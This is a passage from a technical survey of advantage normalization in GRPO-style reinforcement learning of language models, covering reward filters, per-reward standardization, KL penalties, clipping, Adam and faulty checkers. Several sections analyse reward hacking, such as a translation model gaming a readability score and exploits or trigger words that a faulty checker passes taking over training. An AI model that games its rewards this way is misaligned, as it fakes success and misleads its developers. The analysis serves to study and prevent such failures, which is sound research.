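Mean-centering prevented the collapse, but the bonus still brought no gain. Slowly reducing λ to zero didn't help, but reducing it to zero before performance began to fall did. Switching to mean-centering after the collapse didn't help, because the policy no longer had any successes to learn from. Leave-one-out, PPO and a method that standardizes over the whole batch didn't collapse with the same bonus, which suggests that dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the collapse. Most of these results come from single runs.

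The policy's control over the bonus also mattered. When random noise of the same variance replaced the prediction score, success fell to 23%.

### Filtering on the wrong score

Dropping all-fail groups works only if the filter recognizes them. DAPO's published filter checks correctness, but verl, an open-source training library, lets users filter on another score instead. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested what happens when that score is the summed reward. The reward was

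r = correctness − λ · min(length/512, 1)

with length in characters and λ usually 0.3. Among wrong answers, the shortest scores highest. A group of wrong answers with different lengths has unequal totals, so a filter that looks for equal totals keeps it. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages".

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K. After 40 steps, accuracy averaged 75.4% over four runs with the correctness filter, 4.0% with the summed-score filter and 8.0% with no filter. While training was still healthy, the summed-score filter removed about 2 of the 32 groups in a batch, and the correctness filter removed 16 to 24. In the collapsed runs, final responses were only 3 to 18 tokens long. The summed-score filter removed groups whose answers were all wrong only after those answers had become identical, which was too late to prevent the collapse.

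Yu repeated the comparison in verl's own DAPO trainer, which replaces discarded groups with new ones. With the correctness filter, the trainer needed extra responses in 29 of 40 steps, and accuracy reached 76.3%. With the summed-score filter, it never needed extra responses, and accuracy fell to 16.0% without any error or warning from the trainer.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, while lowering λ to 0.1 did not. Suppose the total rewards in an all-wrong group run from −0.30 to −0.05. Standardization gives advantages of about ±1.4, while mean-centering alone gives about ±0.12, well below the ±0.7 typical of a group with both right and wrong answers. In single runs without a filter, Dr. GRPO kept GSM8K accuracy at 71.8%. It also brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 67.5% on MATH, a harder problem set on which GRPO fell to zero.

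The damage also depends on what the secondary reward encourages. In one run each, favoring longer wrong answers and favoring wrong answers in the correct format did not cause collapse within 40 steps. A padded response can still contain its answer, unlike most responses cut to a few tokens. The model's skill matters too. The 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 91.3% on GSM8K, produced at most one all-wrong group per batch. The risk is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where engineers are also most tempted to add secondary rewards.

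The correctness filter also discards groups in which every answer is correct, where the length penalty would have favored concise answers. In the DAPO run with this filter, the average response grew from 271 to 310 tokens despite the penalty.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) standardizes each reward within the group before adding them:

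Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (rₖᵢ − μₖ)/sₖ

where μₖ and sₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k. It then standardizes these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) motivates this with an example of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The totals can be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, and standardizing them gives −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases. (The values are not ±1 because the paper divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.) A response that wins on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that wins on a single reward. With GDPO, the two values are ±1.41 when one response wins on both rewards and ±0.71 when it wins on only one.

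Mean-centering also distinguishes these cases, giving advantages of ±1 and ±0.5. Liu and colleagues answer that in larger groups GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values than mean-centering does. But distinct values aren't useful in themselves, since adding noise would also produce more of them.

A more important change is in the objective. If every reward is 0 or 1, the large-group update before the batch-wide step follows the gradient of

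Σₖ wₖ · 2 arcsin √pₖ

summed over prompts, where pₖ is the probability of earning reward k. The batch-wide step changes only the length of this update. Standardizing the total generally has no effective objective here, because the sum of two such rewards can take three or four values.

The tool-calling experiments trained Qwen2.5 models to call external software in a prescribed format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs per trained version.

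| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that merely dropping the standard deviation can make training unstable. The reward scales suggest a more specific cause. Correctness spans six points and format only one, so correctness dominates a mean-centered sum. It also dominates a standardized sum in most groups, but when all responses in a group tie on correctness, the format coefficient cancels and differences in format produce full-sized advantages. This model may have learned the format through the same cancellation that ruined the ALFWorld agents. Raising the format weight in the mean-centered run would test this explanation.

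Even when each reward is normalized separately, the policy can still optimize the easiest one first. In math training with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, GRPO and GDPO both reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

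Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. With GDPO, it raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME, a math competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also removes the cancellation in all-wrong groups, because none of their responses can receive the length reward.

### Equal influence and saturation

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed the same separate standardization without the batch-wide step. They measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the final advantage. When rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, standardizing the sum gives reward k an influence of σₖ/σ, where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation and σ is the sum's. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have influences of 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each of K rewards separately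 instead gives each an influence of 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards.

The MO-GRPO translation experiments rewarded accuracy and readability. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO learned to exploit the readability score by not translating. When asked for Chinese, it answered in another language 68.7% of the time, up from 14.7% before training. The rate was 70.7% with mean-centering and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. In comparisons with the original model's translations, a language model acting as judge chose MO-GRPO's output 71.7% of the time and GRPO's 33.2% of the time.

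Two further tests suggest that the relative scale of the rewards determined whether the hack occurred. In English-to-Japanese translation, dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation measured in advance also prevented the hack. For Chinese, a large penalty for answering in the wrong language reduced such answers to 1.2%, even with GRPO.

Equal influence becomes a problem once the policy has nearly mastered a reward. If seven of eight responses have the right format, the eighth gets a format advantage of −2.65, however little remains to be gained. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore multiply each reward's weight by

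(1 − sat)^γ

where sat is the batch's average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls the strength of the discount. If every prompt had the same success rate p, then γ = 1 would have the same effect on a right-or-wrong reward as multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − μ, the heuristic for giving easy prompts less weight.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for correctness and brevity. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks was 49.9% with their method, 42.6% with GDPO and 33.2% with GRPO. Some of the gain over GDPO may come from longer answers, which averaged 856 tokens against GDPO's 487. The method treats any gap between a reward and its maximum as room for improvement, so a faulty reward that good responses cannot fully earn would keep its weight. They report that the method is sensitive to corrupted rewards.

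### Separate dimensions of quality

The separate signals can also come from a single preference model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL; Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that compares responses along three learned dimensions, which roughly match contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. The code averages each response's comparison scores within the group, standardizes the averages separately for each dimension, and takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights that depend on the prompt.

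Umer and colleagues prove that a balanced response beats one that exploits a single dimension if its weighted lead on the other dimensions exceeds its weighted deficit on the exploited one. This is true of any weighted sum, standardized or not. Standardization caps each dimension's score at √(G − 1), which limits how far an extreme score on one dimension can outweigh the others.

On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% with GPRL, compared with 41.9% with GRPO and a Bradley–Terry reward model. Using one mean and standard deviation for all three dimensions lowered the win rate by about 4 points and lengthened the average response from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. However, separate normalization didn't prevent drift in longer training. GPRL also has a controller that reduces the weight of any dimension whose share of the variance grows, and tightens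 the KL penalty. Without the controller, the win rate was 3.7 points lower after three passes through the data and 8.7 points lower after five.

### Whether separate normalization resists reward hacking

In the translation experiments, the reward that the policy exploited also varied more than the accuracy reward, so equalizing their variation reduced the exploited reward's influence. If the exploited reward had varied less than the accuracy reward, equalizing would have increased its influence.

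The format bonus of 0.01 shows how large the increase can be. The table compares two groups of eight answers. In the first, all eight are wrong and two get the bonus. The second has one right answer without the bonus, two wrong answers with it, and five wrong answers without it. The table leaves out GDPO's batch-wide step.

| Rule | All wrong: with bonus | Mixed: right | Mixed: wrong, with bonus | Mixed: wrong, no bonus |
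|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-center the sum | +0.0075 | +0.87 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Standardize the sum | +1.73 | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Standardize separately, equal weights | +1.73 | +2.07 | +1.35 | −0.96 |
| Standardize separately, bonus weight 0.01 | +0.017 | +2.64 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Standardizing the sum cancels the bonus's coefficient only when the responses tie on correctness, whereas standardizing each reward separately with equal weights cancels it in every group where the bonus varies. As a result, a wrong answer with a bonus of 0.01 becomes more likely even when the group contains a right answer. To keep the bonus small, engineers have to apply the coefficient after standardization, as in the last row. GDPO's batch-wide step can still make the bonus large again if nearly every group in the batch ties on correctness.

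*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested a version that standardized the prediction bonus separately and capped its contribution at 0.1. Training didn't collapse, but two runs ended at 27.9% and 32.1% success, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the bonus. The bonus contributed at most 0.077 to an advantage, less than the 0.098 it contributed in the harmless mean-centered run. The paper's explanation is that with mean-centering, the bonus's influence fades as the differences between predictions shrink, while separate standardization keeps rescaling those differences to the same size.

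Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when some reward models are less reliable than others. They suggest weighting each model by confidence, which requires evidence other than the scores themselves. Umer and colleagues warn that their own normalization amplifies any bias in the preference model.

Influence is also unequal when some of the rewards share a bias. Suppose two of three reward models give perfectly correlated scores because both mostly measure length, and the third is uncorrelated with them. By MO-GRPO's formula, each of the two has a correlation of 0.89 with the final advantage, while the third has a correlation of 0.45.

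## The probability-ratio clip, the KL penalty and the optimizer

After computing the advantages, the training code usually adds a KL penalty, clips the probability ratio if it updates more than once on the same responses, and passes the gradient to an optimizer, nearly always a version of Adam. The scale of the advantages affects each step differently, so the effect of normalization can be larger or smaller than it appears from the advantage formulas alone.

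### Where a KL penalty lets the policy settle

Without a KL penalty, every objective that increases with the success rate has the same best policy, so the choice between mean-centering and standardization affects only the path training takes to that policy. With a penalty, training settles where a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the added penalty for moving away from the reference model. Normalization rescales the reward but not the penalty, so it also changes the final policy.

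With mean-centering, the policy maximizes J − β · KL, where J is the mean score and β the weight of the penalty. As in QRPO, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the score:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β)

With standardization, the expected update in a large group is

∇J/σ − β ∇KL

A policy settles where this is zero. Multiplying by σ gives ∇J − βσ ∇KL = 0, the same condition with βσ in place of β. A policy flexible enough to represent any distribution therefore settles at

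π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/(βσ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores under π itself, so this is an equation to solve for π.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe βσ as the effective penalty. It is weaker on prompts with low reward variance. In the two earlier groups of eight, it is 54 times weaker on the near-ties than on the group with the exploit. It also weakens as the policy concentrates on one kind of response, whether good or an exploit.

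Right-or-wrong rewards make the difference easy to calculate. Let p₀ be the reference model's success rate and p the rate at which training settles. Without the division,

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(1/β)

and with it,

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p))))

For p₀ = 0.1 and β = 1, the first equation multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 2.7, which gives a success rate of 0.23. The second multiplies them by 7.5 and gives 0.45.

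A smaller β widens the gap. At β = 0.5, p settles at 0.45 under mean-centering, but under standardization in large groups it keeps rising toward 1. As p approaches 1, σ shrinks toward zero, and the effective penalty coefficient shrinks faster than the slope of the KL term grows. For this prompt, p has no resting point below 1 whenever β is less than about 0.7. Groups of eight limit the effect by capping the weight on ∇p at √7, so at β = 0.5 the policy settles near 0.93.

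A weaker penalty on right answers is welcome when the checker is good, but it removes a safeguard when the reward model is biased. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are long, and the reward model scores long responses 0.01 higher but all responses equally otherwise. At β = 1, the share of long responses rises from 50% to 50.2% with mean-centering and to 91% with standardization in groups of eight. Standardization cancels the size of the gap, so a bias of 1 would also give 91%. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in the training library TRL, the share is 56% with mean-centering and practically 100% with standardization.

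### GRPO's own penalty

These formulas assume the exact KL divergence, but GRPO uses a substitute. For each sampled response it subtracts β times

u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x)

The average of this expression over the policy's responses equals the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. However, the code differentiates it while treating the samples as fixed, and so ignores how a change in the policy changes which responses appear. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The policy then settles where

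π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − (r − J)/(βσ))

The table shows the four combinations when rewards are right-or-wrong, β = 1 and groups are large. The 0.1% column can represent a rare exploit that a faulty checker marks correct on a prompt where every other response fails.

| Advantage | Penalty | Settles at, from 10% | Settles at, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering | Exact KL | 23% | 0.3% |
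| Standardization | Exact KL | 45% | 6% |
| Mean-centering | GRPO's term | 32% | 3% |
| Standardization | GRPO's term | 59% | 50% |

GRPO's usual combination, in the last row, lets a response type grow from one in a thousand responses to one in two. Vojnovic and Yun prove that the final rate is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero starting rate. This happens because KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalizes the policy for abandoning responses that are common under the reference model but hardly penalizes it for adopting rare ones.

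GRPO's term is stricter than the exact KL penalty at the other end, where the policy stops producing the reference model's usual responses. The penalty grows quickly there, which keeps the success rate below 100%. At β = 0.5, the success rate on a prompt that starts at 10% settles at 84%, whereas under the exact KL penalty it would rise to 100%. The analysis treats a whole response as a single choice, while real code applies the term to each token, so these percentages are mainly useful for comparing the penalties.

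Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies standardization with the exact KL penalty. In that analysis, training alternates between computing the advantages under the current policy and finding the best policy for those advantages. The success rate follows

pₙ₊₁ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(pₙ(1 − pₙ)))))

apart from a small constant added to the variance. Its resting points are the solutions of the earlier equation, and Mroueh proves that each of them is higher than p₀. A success rate of almost exactly 1 is nearly always one of them. For p₀ = 0.1 and β = 1, small steps lead there only from a success rate above about 97%.

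Mroueh also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with β = 0.1. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, and the rate on some prompts oscillated, as it can in the recursion. At this β, however, the formula predicts a rate above 99.99% for any prompt that the reference model solves at least once in a thousand attempts. Mroueh attributes the gap between this prediction and the result to computational and statistical errors. The KL penalty was evidently not what kept the success rate from rising further. Resting points are a better guide to the direction of a long run than to where a short one ends.

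### Putting the penalty inside the reward

RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages:

r̃ = r − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

With mean-centering, the expected update is the same as when the code adds the exact KL gradient afterward. With standardization it isn't. If σ̃ is the standard deviation of the combined reward, the expected update becomes

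(1/σ̃) ∇(J − β · KL)

as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The division now scales the reward and the penalty alike, so on a single prompt the policy has the same resting point as without normalization, π_ref · exp(r/β) up to a constant.

The policy may be unable to stay at this resting point. Here r̃ is the same for every response, because each response's extra log-probability exactly offsets its extra reward. The standard deviation σ̃ therefore shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches this point, and dividing by σ̃ enlarges the small remaining differences into full-sized updates.

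A second difficulty appears much earlier in training. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty. Standardization then cancels the penalty's coefficient β, as it canceled the coefficient of the format bonus, so even a tiny penalty produces full-sized updates.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on math problems. All three runs that used GRPO with the penalty inside the reward collapsed. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a distortion of GRPO's arcsine objective, since standardizing r̃ makes the penalty's weight vary from prompt to prompt. The cancellation in all-wrong groups is a second, more specific explanation, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

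In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with five responses per prompt. Their experiments are a useful comparison because they used leave-one-out advantages, which involve no division. The table shows four ways of adding the penalty, where u is now the ratio π_ref/π for a single token.

| Penalty per token | Where it enters | Gradient matches the KL penalty | Training |
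|---|---|---|---|
| −log u | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| −log u | Loss | No | Unstable |
| u − log u − 1 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| u − log u − 1 | Loss (as in GRPO) | No | Stable |

The first row is the placement that collapsed under GRPO in the Qwen3 runs. Here it was stable and gave better models, on math and on science questions outside the training domain. This suggests that dividing by the standard deviation caused the collapse in the Qwen3 runs, although the models and data differed. The second row fails because the gradient of −log u is ∇ log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy.

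Yao and colleagues' own method standardizes only the checker's marks, then subtracts β times the sum of log(π/π_ref) over the tokens from the current one to the end of the response. The sum accounts for an early token's effect on how far the rest of the response departs from the reference, which GRPO's usual penalty leaves out because it is computed separately for each token. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 45.2% of AIME 2025 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 22.0% with GRPO's usual penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse, solving 42.2% with the method and 50.9% with the usual penalty. Keeping the penalty out of the standardized reward is well supported, but the evidence for the rest of the method is mixed.

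### The clipped surrogate

Generating responses is expensive, so training code often performs several updates on one batch. After the first, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio ρ = π_new/π_old of a token's new probability to its old one, and they limit the correction by maximizing, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

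where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) confines ρ to that range, and ε is often 0.2. For a positive advantage this equals A · min(ρ, 1 + ε), so the gradient drops to zero once the token has become 20% likelier. For a negative advantage it equals A · max(ρ, 1 − ε), and the gradient drops to zero once the token has become 20% less likely.

On the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, which is inside the clip range. The gradient of ρ there is ∇ log π, so the clipped objective gives the ordinary update A ∇ log π. Gao and colleagues relied on this in their experiments on group-dependent rewards by using each batch for a single update. The effective objectives derived from the advantages alone are therefore exact for such runs but approximate when the code reuses a batch.

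The clip limit doesn't depend on the size of the advantage. If standardization enlarges the advantages of responses with nearly equal rewards, their tokens reach the limit in fewer steps. The probability of a rare exploit that depends on one token can grow by only about 20% per batch, so it would need about 34 batches to go from 0.1% to 50%. Clipping slows the growth of a rare good idea by the same amount, but doesn't prevent either from becoming common.

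Clipping also favors tokens that are already likely. Suppose several responses in a batch reach the same point and the rewards are random, so that positive and negative advantages should cancel on average. If a token's ratio rises above 1.2, clipping removes the updates that would raise it further and keeps those that lower it, so the ratio falls back. If the ratio drops below 0.8, clipping removes the updates that would lower it further, and the ratio rises again. A token with an old probability of 0.01 can cross either limit, but a token with an old probability of 0.9 can cross only the lower one, at 0.72, because the upper one would be a probability of 1.08. Clipping can therefore correct the likely token only upward, and common tokens tend to become more common even when the rewards carry no information.

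### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even random rewards can improve a model's accuracy on math problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 problem set by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Spurious Rewards* proposed that clipping strengthens a model's existing habits, in this case a tendency to reason in code, which works well on MATH-500.

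Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the training algorithms. If the reward is independent of the response, the true gradient is zero, and a method that follows it should leave average performance unchanged. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, performance stayed flat with leave-one-out and with REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model under one random seed and harmed it under another.

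Opposite results from different seeds could also come from noise, so these runs alone don't establish a consistent bias. In a second, more informative test, Oertell and colleagues set up a choice between two options with the same expected reward. Plain REINFORCE showed no bias toward either, but GRPO drifted toward whichever option was already more likely under the starting policy, as expected from the argument about clipping.

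When rewards are random, standardization alone can't produce an average drift on the first update, although some researchers attribute the drift to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. The advantage is independent of the response and averages zero, so its product with ∇ log π also averages zero, whatever the group's standard deviation. Standardization can still make the noise larger, and clipping can then turn that noise into a drift on later updates of the same batch.

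Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains in accuracy. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping changes the update and conclude that the change is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping instead lowers the policy's entropy, making its outputs less varied. They also find that lower entropy doesn't guarantee better accuracy. This is plausible, since concentrating on the policy's most frequent approach helps only if that approach is right more often than the alternatives.

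Data contamination is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* cites figures showing that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If the model has memorized many answers, training that makes it more predictable may simply make it recite them more reliably.

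Contamination doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in QwQ models and in Llama models, where earlier work had not found them. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Many studies comparing advantage formulas trained Qwen models on math and found differences of a few points, much smaller than the gains random rewards can produce on MATH-500. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a formula makes better use of the reward. A control run with random rewards, several seeds and a benchmark newer than the model would make these comparisons more convincing.

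### What Adam cancels

For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it changes the parameter by

learning rate × m/(√v + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual version in GRPO training, also pulls each parameter slightly toward zero. If every gradient doubles, both m and √v double, and the step stays the same. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged if there is no KL penalty and δ is negligible.

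Several differences between normalization rules therefore matter less in practice than in theory. The factor of (G − 1)/G between mean-centering and leave-one-out disappears, and so does a fixed multiplier such as 6. For right-or-wrong rewards, standardized updates are at least twice as long as mean-centered ones, but AdamW removes most of this average difference. It also removes most of the average difference due to GOPO's larger advantages.

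Adam doesn't cancel differences in weight between prompts, because it receives only the combined gradient of the whole batch. If standardization gives the near-ties 54 times as much relative weight, the combined gradient points in a different direction, and rescaling its length can't restore the original direction. However, if only one kind of prompt affects a parameter, Adam does cancel a constant weight on those prompts for that parameter.

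With a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards matters again. Doubling the advantages has the same effect as halving β, because Adam's update depends only on the relative size of the reward and KL gradients. The constant δ can also restore some dependence on scale. Fontana and colleagues note that PyTorch sets it to 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which can be comparable in size to small gradients, and papers often don't report the value.

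Adam can also weaken the effect of a ceiling on rewards, even with mean-centering. If most prompts reach the flat top of a sigmoid together, all the gradients shrink. Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, gradually shrinks too, which restores much of the step size. The ceiling still reduces the weight of high-scoring prompts relative to others in the batch, but slowing training as a whole also requires something that doesn't shrink with the reward gradients, such as a KL penalty or a falling learning rate.

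### Momentum past the clip

The running average m also weakens ratio clipping. When a token reaches the limit, its gradient becomes zero, but m still contains the gradients from earlier steps, so Adam keeps moving the parameters in the same direction. If all gradients became zero, m would shrink by a factor β₁ at each step and √v by a factor √β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of the two averages. Each step would then be β₁/√β₂ times as long as the one before.

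For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Fontana and colleagues calculate that the first step after clipping is about 92% as long as the last step before it, and the fifth is about two thirds as long. Together, these five steps move the parameters about as far as four steps of the original length. In ordinary gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, the steps shrink similarly, to 90% of the original length at the first step and 59% at the fifth step.

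The calculation describes the extreme case in which clipping zeroes the gradients for the whole batch. In a real update, other tokens and prompts still contribute gradients, which may oppose the momentum or add to it. Still, ε is not a strict bound on how far probabilities can move, and the probability of a rare exploit may grow by more than 20% per batch. The overshoot is largest when the code takes many steps on each batch, which is also when clipping matters most. Fontana and colleagues observe that GRPO-style training converges with a single update per batch, where clipping is inactive, and suggest that future methods might omit clipping.

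## Wrong scores: faulty checkers and unreliable reward models

An effective objective describes what training does with the scores it receives. When a checker passes wrong answers or a reward model overrates bad ones, the update still follows that objective. The effect on the quality the scores were meant to measure depends on the pattern of the errors, so the same proportion of wrong scores may only slow training in one run but ruin the policy in another.

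### Random checker errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze GRPO with a checker that errs at random. Let a be the policy's true accuracy on a prompt. The checker passes a right answer with probability t, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false-positive rate. The probability that it passes a response is

p = t·a + f·(1 − a) = f + (t − f)·a

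If t and f are fixed numbers, ∇p = (t − f)∇a. Mean-centering follows ∇p, so it raises true accuracy whenever t exceeds f. Standardization in large groups follows

((t − f)/√(p(1 − p))) ∇a

The divisor is positive, so the sign of t − f, known as Youden's index, again decides the direction. Rad and colleagues then let a single parameter control the accuracy, which gives

da/dτ = η · ((t − f)/√(p(1 − p))) · a²(1 − a)²

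where τ is training time and η the learning rate. If t exceeds f, accuracy climbs toward 100% from any starting point above zero. If the two are equal, accuracy doesn't change on average, and if f is larger, it falls to zero. Random errors therefore change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, as long as the checker is better than chance. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

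In a run of limited length, the rate matters too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that final accuracy in these experiments was 20.8% with clean marks. At an index of 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Mean-centering alone would give both kinds of error the same expected update, so standardization may explain part of the difference. Suppose true accuracy is 15%. A checker with t = 0.3 and f = 0 passes 4.5% of responses, and one with t = 1 and f = 0.7 passes 74.5%. The first checker's rewards have a smaller standard deviation, so its updates are 2.1 times as large as the second's in large groups and 1.2 times as large in groups of eight.

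False negatives also slow learning late in training. With t = 1, the standard deviation shrinks as accuracy nears 100%, and dividing by it makes the remaining error fall in proportion to 1/τ². Any steady rate of false negatives keeps the marks varying, so the error falls only in proportion to 1/τ, as it does under mean-centering.

### Independent and shared errors

Flipping each mark with probability ε gives an index of 1 − 2ε. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that standardization cancels this factor exactly, because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. But the code standardizes the noisy marks, whose standard deviation includes the noise. At Hou's starting accuracy of 18.3%, flipping 10% of marks leaves 76% of the clean update in groups of eight, slightly less than the 80% that mean-centering alone would leave.

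Wrong marks nevertheless had little measured effect on accuracy. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K for 80 steps. The model reached 44.4% with correct marks, and 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs with 10% of the marks flipped. The Adam optimizer, which removes most differences in overall scale, explains this small effect better than the division does.

The effect of checker errors also depends on whether they are independent within a group. If the checker flips all eight marks together, every advantage changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same. When this happens with probability ε, the average update is exactly 1 − 2ε times the clean one, and groups whose answers all get the same mark still produce no update. Independent flips can give these groups an update. If all eight answers are wrong, 10% flips give a 57% chance that at least one passes. A single accidental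 pass gets an advantage of +2.65 under standardization and +0.875 under mean-centering. These errors cancel on average but add noise. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7.

Real errors fall between these extremes. Xin (2026) measured them in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight math responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight responses provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent responses would. Errors clustered strongly when answers were fractions, roots or symbolic expressions, and almost not at all when answers had units. Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty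 of the prompt, which all eight responses share.

Shared errors aren't always worse. When a checker rejects every right answer because of its format, all responses in the group get the same score and the policy learns nothing from them. A wrong answer key does more damage. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, and 1% of its responses match a faulty key. On this prompt t is 0 and f is 0.1, so the index is negative and training lowers the true accuracy, even if the checker is accurate on other prompts. The measured pass rate is 1%, the same as on a very hard problem, so standardization gives the prompt the extra weight meant for hard problems.

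### Errors that the policy can learn

The random-error analysis treats f as fixed, but f rises as the policy learns to produce an exploit, a kind of wrong answer that the checker reliably passes.

A high Youden's index at the start of training does not prevent an exploit from taking over. Suppose 1% of responses are right, 3% use an exploit that always passes, and the rest fail. The checker passes every right answer and only 3% of wrong ones, for an index of 0.97. But right answers and exploits both pass, so they get the same advantage. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of right answer compete, training converges to the kind that was most common at the start, and an exploit that always passes behaves like one more kind of right answer. If each of the three response types has one parameter controlling its log-probability, the share of right answers peaks below 5% and then declines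 as the exploit takes over. On this single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation only speeds this up.

In one of Hou's experiments, the checker rewarded the correct answer format and ignored the answer itself. Before training, it passed all the right answers and 93% of the wrong ones, so its index was about 0.07. If its errors had been random, the policy would have improved slowly toward full accuracy. Instead, because formatting a response correctly was easier than solving the problem, the share of well-formatted responses rose to 97%, while accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs, compared with 44.4% with correct marks.

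In controlled arithmetic experiments for *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any response containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a loss. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave.

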